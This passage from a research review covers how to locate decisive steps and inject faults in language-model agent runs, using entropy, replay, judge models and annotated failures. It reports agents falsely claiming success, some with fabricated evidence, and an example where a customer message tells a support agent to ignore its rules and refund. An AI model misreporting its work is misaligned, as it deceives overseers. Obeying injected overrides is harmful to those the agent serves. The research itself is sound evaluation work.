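*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) avoids this problem by also trying tokens the model didn't write. At each position, it records the most probable alternatives, continues the text from each, and compares the outcomes. It would find the choice in state A even in a successful run, as long as the wrong order was among the alternatives it tried. Applied to tool calls, this would be close to estimating action values and would take a similar amount of computation.

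Sampling noise is a serious problem for such methods. *Forking Fast* (2026), which looks for estimates that take less compute, finds that with enough samples the outcome probabilities are stable or drift slowly almost everywhere, but change suddenly at a few forking points. With fewer samples, random jumps in the estimates can look like forks.

The same problem affects an apparent finding about confident errors. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran 64 continuations from every token of seven models' answers to mathematics problems. It marked a token as a cliff if the estimated chance of success fell by at least 0.18 (more where the estimates were noisier). Qwen3-8B had given 47.9 percent of its cliff tokens a probability above 99 percent. This share was higher for larger models in the same family, which seems to suggest that stronger models make more of their decisive errors with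 confidence.

But by the formula above, such a token can't lower the chance of success by more than 1 point, provided the continuations use the same probabilities. So these cliffs are probably noise or the result of a mismatch in the measurements. At a true success rate of 50 percent, noise alone would produce about three cliffs per 1,000 tokens, and a long answer contains thousands of tokens. The cliffs at less probable tokens are more credible. Tokens that were not the most probable option made up 17.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's cliffs but only 3.1 percent of all its tokens. Resampling from just before a cliff also helped. For one Llama model on school-level problems, 60 percent of new attempts succeeded when they started just before the first cliff, compared with 23 percent just after it.

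The chance of success doesn't drop when a model writes a confident error, because that chance was already low. In an agent's task, the drop may come earlier, when a tool returns a misleading result.

### Entropy after a tool result

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy in agents that search the web or run Python code. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and it rose more after search results than after Python output.

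They used this to choose where to branch during training. After each tool result, their method compares the entropy of the agent's next few tokens with the entropy at the start of the attempt. If entropy has risen enough, the method starts extra continuations from that point. On ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, a Llama model trained this way averaged 55.3 points, compared with 51.1 for the standard method, GRPO. A Qwen model needed half as many tool calls during training as it did with GRPO. The comparison methods all sampled whole attempts, so the gain may come from branching itself rather than from using entropy to choose where to branch. Giving entropy a moderate weight worked best, and performance fell when the weight was high.

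High-entropy steps also tend to follow one another. The follow-up method in *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises several high-entropy branches in a row, so that a few uncertain attempts don't use up the budget. A developer who put faults at the ten highest-entropy steps could likewise end up testing only one uncertain stretch of a single run.

In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy identifies the tokens that affect the outcome. They resampled continuations from different tokens and found that higher entropy did not reliably mean more varied outcomes. Some of the highest-entropy tokens were just rare words, such as names of months. The highest-entropy tokens were spread throughout the agent's reasoning, not concentrated at tool calls. This is compatible with the rise in entropy that Dong and colleagues measured, because an agent usually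 writes far more reasoning than the few dozen tokens after each tool result.

The training method APPO multiplies entropy by a measure of how much recent training has raised the probability of the text that follows. Replacing this product with entropy alone lowered the average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 57.9 to 57.0 for one model and from 58.1 to 56.3 for another. Entropy alone was only slightly worse as a guide for training, even though it was an unreliable guide to individual decisions.

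### Predicting agents' mistakes

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty predicts failure in an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures. The log-probabilities of its tokens added no information about failure beyond what the length of the run already provided.

Behaviour was more informative. Kumar and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is guessing). The amount of text the agent wrote had an AUROC of 0.802 by itself. Adding signals such as the phrase "not working" and unexpected screen changes raised this to 0.828, but the difference was not statistically significant.

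The extra signals were more useful while the agent was still working. An alarm based on them caught 42 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 7 percent of successful runs. It caught none of the failures in document tasks, where the failed runs ended quickly and without visible trouble. In one of them, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about formatting. Such an alarm also has limited use for placing faults, because repetition and changes of strategy often begin after the decisive step.

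Zhao and colleagues judge individual tool calls instead. A second, smaller model reads the same history as the agent and the call it proposes, and they use the second model's probabilities to score the call. They tried four scores:

- the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the call is correct (the verdict)
- the likelihood of the argument values
- the same likelihood minus what it would be without the user's request
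- whether the second model prefers the chosen tool to similar ones

The best score depended on the type of error. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether a call, or in AppWorld a whole attempt, is correct.

| Benchmark | Typical error | Best single score | AUROC | Verdict | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | the action as a whole | verdict | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.788 |
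| NESTFUL | argument values | likelihood of values | 0.643 | 0.594 | 0.620 |
| BFCL, missing parameter | a required value is unavailable | likelihood of values | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.528 |
| BFCL, missing function | wrong tool | preference among tools | 0.681 | 0.592 | 0.624 |

Resampling the agent to check its consistency worked poorly for the two commercial models that nearly always repeated their calls, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62. Scores from a separate model reached 0.72 to 0.77 on the same calls. On difficult programming problems, the agent's stated confidence scored 0.598 and the separate model's verdict scored 0.825.

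The sign can also reverse here. In some settings, calls with a higher likelihood were more often wrong, because the most natural-looking value was not the one the user had asked for. Suppose a customer wants a refund for the older of two orders, but refunds usually concern the newer one. The second model might give the newer order a probability of 70 percent without the request and 60 percent with it. The newer order still has the higher raw likelihood. Subtracting the log-probability without the request from the log-probability with it gives −0.15 for the newer order and 0.29 for the older one, which correctly ranks the older order first. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers need labelled examples from their own setting to determine whether a higher score indicates a correct call or a wrong one.

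The method did not work on the individual calls in τ²-bench, where the typical error is leaving out a necessary action. It also can't detect an error if the deciding fact is missing from the history. For example, if a fault replaces the right order record with a false one, the second model reads the same false record and may well approve the wrong refund.

A developer could use this weakness by giving the second model the true tool result, then the false one, and comparing the probability it assigns to the right call in each case. The difference would estimate how much the fault is likely to sway the agent, which is the first factor in the fault effect. The comparison takes two passes of a small model, at roughly 0.15 seconds each. It works only if the second model reacts to false information much as the agent does, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

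### Settled, but not necessarily right

Another way to look for decisive steps is to find when an agent settles on a course of action. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to do this using hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They ran a Llama agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information, and at each step measured how similar the hidden states were across the ten runs.

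When similarity at step 4 was higher, the runs varied less in length (correlation −0.35). The correlation was −0.57 for easy questions but almost zero (−0.02) for hard ones, where a warning would be most useful.

Much of the similarity arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence. The similarity of the retrieved texts was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added nothing significant. A developer can compare retrieved texts without access to the model's internals.

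The similarity of hidden states also didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference within the noise. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs less varied than adding neutral text of the same length, but not more accurate. Convergence could still help in choosing when to inject a fault, since a false result may have more influence before an agent settles than after, but none of these experiments injected one.

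### The confident error

Suppose a fault in state A swaps the details of the two orders, and the agent chooses the wrong one 95 percent of the time. The fault effect is 0.72. But entropy is 0.20 both with and without the fault, because it depends on how the probability is spread, not on which action is correct. A developer who looks only for high entropy will miss this error.

The error can also make later steps look safer. Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, notes that a confidently wrong action can produce a misleading tool result, which raises the agent's apparent certainty at the next step. After selecting the wrong order, the refund agent sees an order page for the right product and customer, so its entropy may be near zero just before it issues the refund. Choosing high-entropy steps would therefore place faults in the wording of the search rather than at the refund.

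Low entropy is no better as a general rule for choosing steps when the agent is confident in nearly every tool call. It is more practical to start with the few calls that make lasting changes, corrupt the information behind each one, and sample the agent's next choice with and without the corruption. If an agent makes the same choice 95 percent of the time, about five samples of each version are enough to reveal a reversal like the one in state A.

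## Replay experiments on language-model agents

Replay is the most direct way to find out whether a fault at a given step makes the task fail. The experimenter returns the agent to that step many times and lets it finish the task, with and without the fault. Sampling only the agent's next choice shows whether the fault changes what the agent does, but not whether the task then fails.

### How a replay works

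Suppose the refund agent has completed a run, and the developer wants to know how much a wrong search result would have mattered. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Restore the run to the moment before the search result arrives, with the same messages in the agent's history and the same records in the shop's database.
2. Give the agent either the true result or a false one, such as a list that omits the second order.
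3. Let the same agent carry on alone to the end, and check whether the refund is correct.
4. Repeat both versions many times with fresh random seeds, so that the agent's choices can vary.
5. Subtract the success rate with the false result from the success rate with the true one to estimate the fault effect.

Most replay experiments change something else. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five changes: resampling the agent's action, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history, and switching to another model from that step on. Replacing a tool result corresponds to a tool fault. Forcing an action measures a difference between action values, which is only the second factor in the fault-effect formula.

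The version without the fault also needs new continuations, because the recorded outcome is only one of several that could have occurred. Canale and Soulis (2026, *ReplayRCA*) collected 62 failed runs from agents that had failed the same task repeatedly. When they restored these runs at a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue, it succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. If new continuations were compared only with the recorded failures, a correction that had no effect would have seemed to rescue more than a quarter of the runs.

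### Restoring a run exactly

One way to restore a run is to save a copy of the environment. Nian and colleagues did this for coding agents by saving the conversation and the container that held the agent's files. Another way is to start again and repeat the recorded actions. Canale and Soulis did this in a simulated online shop, and checked that every tool result matched the recording byte for byte before they changed anything.

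Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck stores the tools' responses instead. It returns the stored response whenever the agent repeats a call from the original run, and uses the real tool once the agent makes a new call. This works with tools that the developer can't copy, but the new calls may have real consequences. A thousand continuations of the refund task could send out a thousand refunds, so every tool that makes changes has to run in a sandbox. Shah uses mock tools and leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

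A restored copy of an agent's saved state can appear identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. The copies had the same hash (a fingerprint of the data) as the originals and started from the same random seed. The five copies of each state always behaved the same way as one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots didn't record the run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies had different tool failures. Restoring that position removed all the differences.

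The final grades were the same throughout because the experiment's scripted policy retried failed calls, so a developer who compared only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The problem is particularly relevant to fault injection, where random tool failures are common, because the two versions of a replay may differ by more than the one fault under study. If both versions use fresh randomness, the extra failures average out but add noise. Using the same random numbers for the tools in both versions removes some of that noise.

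Repeating the model's own output exactly is harder. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to make output predictable, while a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed produces the same output every time. Measuring a fault's effect doesn't require exact repetition, because the effect is a difference between success rates.

The environment also has to match the false result. If the agent reads that a refund failed, the developer must decide whether the money has moved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the reverse case, in which someone repairs the agent's history but leaves the damage in the environment, creating a situation the agent would never encounter.

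### What the continuations cost

If the success rates with and without the fault are $p_1$ and $p_0$, and each version has $n$ continuations, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

When both success rates are near 50 percent, 16 continuations of each version give a standard error of about 0.18, so the estimate of a true effect of 0.2 could easily be 0 or 0.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires 200 continuations of each version. The standard error is smaller when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. For example, it is 0.08 with 16 continuations of each version when both success rates are 95 percent.

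Scoring every step of a 40-step trajectory by comparing the agent's original action with four alternatives takes 3,200 runs, with 16 continuations for each action. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) ran 27,520 continuations with a small model, which took 28 hours on one A100 graphics processor and produced 82 million tokens. At the same rate, the 3,200 runs would take a little over three hours and produce 9.5 million tokens. A larger model or a longer task would take more compute.

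Ranking the steps by estimated effect adds another error, because the highest estimates tend to be too high. Suppose a fault has no effect at any of the 40 steps, and the developer measures each step with 16 continuations of each version. The largest of the 40 estimates will still be nearly 0.4 on average. The developer therefore has to measure the top-ranked steps again with fresh continuations. One plan is to run 8 continuations of each version at every step, then 200 of each at the five most promising steps. That takes 2,640 runs, compared with 16,000 for 200 of each at every step, although the first pass will miss some moderate effects.

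Training methods often use far fewer continuations. In *STeCa*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for household tasks to correct its mistakes as it goes. They estimated the chance of success after each action from five continuations, and flagged an action if its estimate was any lower than the estimate for the expert's action just before it. If the true chance is 50 percent after both actions, the second estimate will still be lower 38 percent of the time, and the method will flag a harmless action as a mistake.

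When Wang and colleagues flagged an action, another model wrote a reflection that led back to the expert's action, and they trained the agent on the corrected trajectory. The agent's average success rate in two household simulators was 70.9 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the best earlier method. Noise in the flags is a bigger problem for a developer who places one fault based on one flag, because training can average over thousands of them.

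### Measuring the same steps twice

Zhang tested how reproducible replay scores are by measuring everything twice. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working in ALFWorld. From each of 43 recorded attempts, Zhang took four steps spread across the attempt, or 172 in all. At each one, the agent restarted 16 times with the action it had originally taken and 16 times with each of four alternatives. The score is

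$$A_t = p(a_{\text{original}}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p(a_k)$$

where $p$ is the share of continuations that succeed. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with new seeds. The table compares the full second set with the first set at different numbers of continuations.

| Continuations per action, first set | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
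| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

Pearson correlation measures how well the two sets agree on the size of the scores, and Spearman correlation measures how well they agree on the order. More continuations improved the Pearson correlation much more than the Spearman correlation, probably because a few steps had large effects that appeared in both sets, while most had scores near zero whose order was largely noise. In the second set, with 16 continuations per action, the typical confidence interval was 0.59 wide. A score of zero could be ruled out for only 3 of the 172 steps, though the other 169 may still have mattered.

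The order was somewhat more consistent among steps of the same attempt, which are the steps a developer usually needs to compare. The four steps of each attempt form six pairs, for a total of 258. In 108 pairs, the two steps tied in at least one set. The order was the same in both sets for 103 of the remaining 150 pairs, or 69 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Sixteen continuations may therefore be enough to find a step that stands out, but not to rank the rest.

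Like max minus mean, Zhang's score averages over actions, so it can understate the danger of a single bad action. If the original action and three alternatives each succeed 90 percent of the time and a fourth alternative always fails, the score is only 0.225.

### Cheap scores compared with replay

Zhang also compared replay with scores that need no continuations. For one score, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated each step −1, 0 or 1. Another, called implicit credit, is based on the probability a model assigns to the agent's action when given the outcome of the attempt. For this comparison Zhang used an older set of replays, with only three continuations per action.

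The judge's scores correlated weakly with the replay results. The median correlation within an attempt was 0.114, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024). For implicit credit, the median was 0.019, with an interval that includes zero. When Zhang subtracted the correlation obtained from one shuffled copy of the scores, neither score had a clear lead. Against the 16-continuation replays, the judge's median correlation was 0.775, but only 13 of the 43 attempts had enough variation to calculate one, and the interval ran from 0 to 0.775.

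A more practical test used the 30 failed attempts. Each score selected one of the four steps in an attempt. The confidence score selected the step where the agent's own tokens had the lowest average log-probability. At the selected step, Zhang took the alternative action that had succeeded most often in the first set of replays, and used the second set to measure how well it did.

| Step selected by | Success with original action | Success with chosen alternative | Gain (points) | Lead over random steps (points, with interval) |
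|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 | 3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest implicit credit | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 | 3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% | 5.0 | 3.5 (0.0 to 9.0) |
| Random choice | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.1 | |

At the low-confidence steps, the chosen alternative raised success by 8.54 points over repeating the original action, and the interval excludes zero. But much of that gain didn't depend on confidence. Zhang later split the gain into three parts by comparing the selected steps with the average of all four steps. Switching to the best alternative gained 3.8 points at the average step. Another 2.4 points arose because the original action did worse at the selected steps than at the average step. Only the remaining 2.3 points arose because the alternative did better at the selected steps than at the average step, and the interval for that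 part runs from −2.7 to 8.7.

The experiment therefore does not show whether low-confidence steps are better places to intervene than randomly chosen ones. The matching results for implicit credit add little evidence, because the two methods selected the same step in 23 of the 30 attempts.

The rule for choosing the alternative may also be less useful than the main experiment suggested. In that experiment, choosing by success counts raised success by 7.5 points over taking the first alternative listed. Zhang then ran fresh continuations of the same 30 attempts and used the scores to select from all eligible steps, not just four. The advantage fell to 0.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. Several things changed between the two tests, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

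These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model in one household simulator, and the recovery test covers only 30 failures. The recovery test also concerns steps where a better action could rescue a failing agent, not steps that the agent normally gets right.

### Finding the last step that could still save a run

Shah uses replay to find which step caused a bad outcome. In one example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision made in the step before. To find that decision, Shah returns to each step, lets the agent choose its action again, and measures how often the outcome changes.

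Replaying from an early step also reruns every later choice, so a success doesn't show that the early step caused the failure. Suppose the refund agent read the policy and then picked the wrong one of two orders. With the values used earlier for state A, replaying from the choice between orders would give an 86 percent chance of success. Replaying from the policy step would give the same 86 percent, although reading the policy had nothing to do with the failure. Replaying from the step after the wrong choice would give 10 percent.

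Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again makes a statistically clear difference. With 16 continuations, that would usually be the choice of order. With 200, the 10 percent chance at the next step would also be clearly above zero, so the rule would select that step instead. The step selected therefore depends partly on how many continuations the developer runs. Comparing runs with and without a fault avoids this problem, because both versions rerun everything after the step.

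Some failures require two mistakes. In one of Shah's simulated tests, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each has a 30 percent chance of going wrong. If both went wrong in the original run, choosing again at both steps lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100 to 9 percent, a total effect of 0.91. Rerunning from one step at a time would give an effect of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

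Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It averages how much each step adds when held fixed, across the different orders in which the steps could be fixed. In one test, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about zero for a third that didn't, close to the correct values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. The method also found the decisive step in a simulated three-step task. Both tests used small models with known answers, so they are a good check of the arithmetic but don't show how well the method works on real agents.

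### Faults injected into recorded coding runs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the largest fault-injection experiment of this kind in *VERSE*, a study of automatic improvements to coding agents. They took 297 runs in which an agent had fixed a software bug and replayed each one unchanged to confirm that it still passed the tests. They then replayed the runs with one step changed each time, for a total of 3,868 injections of 15 kinds.

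Overall, 35.7 percent of the injections turned success into failure, but the rate varied widely with the kind of fault. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure in 44 to 50 percent of cases, while faults in the agent's context did so in only 6.7 percent. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure most often, in 99.2 percent of cases, and cutting off part of the context did so least often, in 0.4 percent. In a smaller test with pairs of faults, 81 percent of the runs failed.

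These percentages only approximate the effects of faults. The agent takes over only after all its recorded actions have been replayed, so it can't react to a fault until late in the run. The figures may therefore overstate the harm from faults the agent would have noticed and repaired. They may also understate the harm from missing context, since the recorded actions stay the same whatever the agent would have read. Several of the faults, such as a subtly wrong fix or stopping too early, are mistakes by the agent, not its tools. The results are broken down by kind of fault, not by where in the run it occurred, so they don't show which steps are the best targets.

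Wang and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of steps that would reproduce a run's result, counting each message as a step. The median successful run fixed the bug with 4 of its 127 steps, and the median failed run failed the same tests with 8 of its 129. This suggests that long runs contain few essential steps. But the agent continued on its own after the last of the kept steps, so it may have redone some of the missing work, and a fault in a dropped step might still have changed the result.

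### Model judges tested by replay

Having a model read a finished run and name the decisive step takes far less computation than running thousands of continuations. Wang and colleagues could check the accuracy of this method in VERSE because they knew which step they had altered. In 1,354 runs that failed after an injected fault, a model that read the run included the right category of fault in its list of candidates 98.7 percent of the time. It named the exact step in only 36.9 percent of cases and came within one step in 57.3 percent. It found the exact step 95.6 percent of the time when the fault was a corrupted tool argument, but never when it was a duplicated retry.

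Canale and Soulis grade a diagnosis of a failed run by testing whether its proposed correction helps the agent succeed. A model reads one of 62 failed runs, most of them about late-delivery refunds or product recalls, and names a step and a replacement action. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so any step where the correction raises the success rate is a valid answer.

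The best of 13 models raised success by 51.3 points on average, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. In one 44-step run, nine models chose to correct the customer's email at step 43, which raised success from 1 of 5 continuations to 4 or 5. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and success fell from 3 of 5 continuations to none.

Agreement among models is therefore a loose guide. Canale and Soulis also ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the step that most others chose, and this ranking correlated at only 0.43 with the ranking by successful repairs. When they made GPT-6.1 Sol always intervene at the last step instead of choosing a step by reading the run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. GPT-6 Luna was also inconsistent, choosing the same step in only 74 percent of cases when it diagnosed the runs a second time.

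The first test also showed the models that each run had failed, whereas a developer usually injects a fault into a run that would otherwise succeed. In a second test, models followed a run as it happened, without being shown how it would end, and could replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score on the same failed runs was 30.6 points, down from 45.2 with hindsight. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between the two.

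Another type of replay needs no continuations. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, took 596 failed runs from τ-bench and checked, after each change to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The agent made a change that ruled this out in only 66 runs (11 percent). The share was nearly 40 percent in airline tasks but about 2 percent in retail tasks. Most of the other failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a human.

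The agent in these runs succeeded only about one time in ten, so a stronger agent may fail differently. But the result matters for the refund example, because a fault may make the agent give up instead of paying the wrong amount. A developer who checks only for wrong payments would count such a fault as harmless.

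## Annotated failures of coding and tool-using agents

A developer with a collection of failed runs can look for decisive steps by reading them, which takes people's time but no new runs. *Failure as a Process* is the most detailed study of this kind. It covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. The runs come from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each used with three scaffolds, the software that passes commands and results between a model and its environment. The agents failed in 1,184 runs.

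Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each failed run. Two people then checked the draft against the full run and settled any disagreements by discussion. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for the causes of errors and at least 0.94 for the timing (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But both had read the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

### Early errors and late signs

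The annotators marked up to three moments in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, judged from the whole run, and it isn't always the agent's first error. Lock-in is the step after which they saw no correct recovery. The visible sign is the first output that shows something went wrong.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents typically made the decisive error about a quarter of the way through.

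These medians seem to suggest that agents had about five steps in which to recover, but the median window between error and lock-in was only one step. The two figures differ because the run with the median error usually isn't the run with the median lock-in. Five invented runs show how this can happen:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 3 | step 3 | 0 |
| 2 | step 5 | step 6 | 1 |
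| 3 | step 7 | step 22 | 15 |
| 4 | step 12 | step 12 | 0 |
| 5 | step 20 | step 21 | 1 |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 |

In the real data, 39.1 percent of decisive errors locked in immediately, while in 239 runs (about a fifth) more than ten steps passed before the error locked in. The median delay before the first visible sign needs the same caution, especially since it covers only the runs in which a sign appeared.

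In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes folders. The command produced no output and did not change the folder. The agent took the lack of output to mean that the command had worked, and this was the decisive error. By step 6 it had started building the site in the wrong folder, which the annotators marked as lock-in. It wrote pages for 16 more steps without an error message. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the repository and found that it wasn't in one.

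Step 6 was reversible, because the agent could still have moved the pages. Lock-in here refers to what the agent did afterwards, whereas a payment or a deletion makes a lasting change whatever the agent does next. A more careful agent might have recovered at step 23.

### What the agents got wrong

More than half of the decisive errors (57.9 percent) came from misusing information that was already available. Another 32.8 percent came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4 percent from obstacles in the environment or from causes that fit no other type. *Failure as a Process* divides these groups further:

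| Group | Cause | Share of decisive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information | Acting on an unverified assumption (a false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence | Missing knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8% |
| Environment | External obstacle | 8.8% |
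| | Other | 0.6% |

An explicit error message can also lead an agent to a false premise. One agent tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and got an error because the computer had no such program. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its second attempt combined a command that created the folder without `sudo` and a command that used `sudo`, which would run only if the first succeeded. The second command ran and failed. The resulting error was therefore evidence that the agent did have permission to create the folder, but the agent read it as confirming that it didn't, and eventually built the folder in the wrong place.

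Wrong actions often result from an earlier mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had models classify 6,967 mistakes that people had marked in software and terminal tasks. Faulty actions were the largest group, at 45.1 percent, but only 35 percent of them were new errors, compared with 69 percent of reasoning mistakes. Mistakes also came in runs. In software tasks, agents made a mistake 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. A developer who places faults where mistakes are most frequent would therefore tend to pick steps that come after the original mistake.

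An error doesn't usually cause a run to fail. In *Failure as a Process*, 71 percent of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one before lock-in in 92 percent of successful runs, compared with 37 percent of failed ones.

Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake 76 percent of the time but still solved 72 percent of those tasks, because failing tests exposed the problem. Agents in terminal tasks noticed their mistakes more often but solved only 19 percent of the tasks. A false tool result is therefore likely to do less harm if a later test contradicts it.

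In 26 percent of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process*, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually at or after lock-in. A developer measuring a fault's effect therefore has to check the final state of the environment rather than rely on the agent's report.

### Catching the error in time

The same study tested whether a model could detect these failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 2,659 beginnings taken from 600 runs, half of which failed. For each beginning, it judged whether the run had already locked in, without information about how the run ended.

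The monitor's alarms were right 82 percent of the time, but it caught only 18.2 percent of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8 percent when also given the main requirements. Its median lead time was zero, and it flagged at most 8.7 percent of failures before lock-in. Adding the requirements helped most with errors that look normal to a reader who doesn't know the goal. It raised the share caught from 3 to 22 percent for neglected requirements and from 15 to 32 percent for false premises, but only from 38 to 42 percent for environment errors.

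This is discouraging for a tool that would watch an agent and inject a fault as soon as a step seemed decisive. Such a tool would have a slightly different task, though, because it would look for steps where an error would do harm, while the monitor looked for errors that had already happened. A developer can also choose steps from finished runs, which avoids having to identify them while the agent is working.

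### Two ways to blame a step

Most work on locating failures builds on a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, in which people had marked the agent and the step responsible. A step contains a decisive error if correcting its action, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

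$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting the action at step } t \text{ turns failure into success}\,\}$$

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition for its "critical error", and adds that the rest of the run must also "unfold correctly" after the correction. Taken literally, this would count harmless errors as critical. Suppose the refund agent misspells the customer's name in its first search, corrects the spelling, and later picks the wrong order. If it had spelled the name correctly and done everything afterwards correctly, the refund would have been right, so the misspelling would be the earliest decisive error.

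Under their instructions, annotators exclude errors that the agent later repaired or that never affected the outcome. This matters because failed runs contain many errors. In a sample of 50 failed runs from two older benchmarks, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.62 errors per run. Agents later repaired 61.9 percent of the errors other than the critical one.

Rahman and colleagues use a stricter test, which judges a decision only on the evidence the agent had at the time. This matters for injected faults. If the order search silently drops the second order, an agent that refunds the only order it can see has made no mistake by this test, but it has made one by the Who&When definition, because choosing the other order would have saved the run. People who use the stricter test would tend to miss errors caused by a convincing false result.

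Qi and colleagues also had people annotate 486 failed runs, 400 of them from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and the rest from coding. Critical errors tended to come in the middle of a run or later, rather than in the first quarter. They suggest this is because agents first gather information from the customer or the code, and only then make the decision that goes wrong.

In one of the airline runs, a customer with a budget of $200 wanted to upgrade to business class. The shared policy required every flight in a booking to be in the same class. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152. When it submitted the change, the system charged for both flights and the payment failed. The agent blamed the payment method, tried several others, and then handed the customer to a human. The agent had also made an arithmetic error at step 13, but correcting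 it would not have made the upgrade possible. The annotators and TrajDebug, the error-finding method that gives the paper its name, all chose step 25, which was a message to the customer, not a tool call.

### How often models find the marked step

In 2025, the best method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested found the exact step in 14.2 percent of the Who&When runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 30.4 and 36.4 percent for five methods that all used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also introduces a harder set of 1,140 failed runs, on which the same five methods found at most 13.2 percent of the marked steps.

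The next table shows the best exact-match results from a model that only reads the run and from a method designed for the purpose. The LongRCA figures are for a sample of 200 runs.

| Runs | Average length (steps) | Best model reading the run | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | 9 | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Who&When, hand-designed systems | 52 | 27.6% | 25.9% |
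| τ²-bench customer service | 29 | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro coding | 120 | 17.4% | 24.4% |
| LongRCA sample | about 160 | 17.0% | 31.5% |

In Rahman and colleagues' runs, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8 percent of software tasks and 32.3 percent of terminal tasks. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on the human labels, so part of the difficulty may lie in learning what the annotators count as a mistake. *AgentAtlas* (2026) similarly suggests that, in near misses, some models name the step where the error shows up, while the label gives the decision that caused it.

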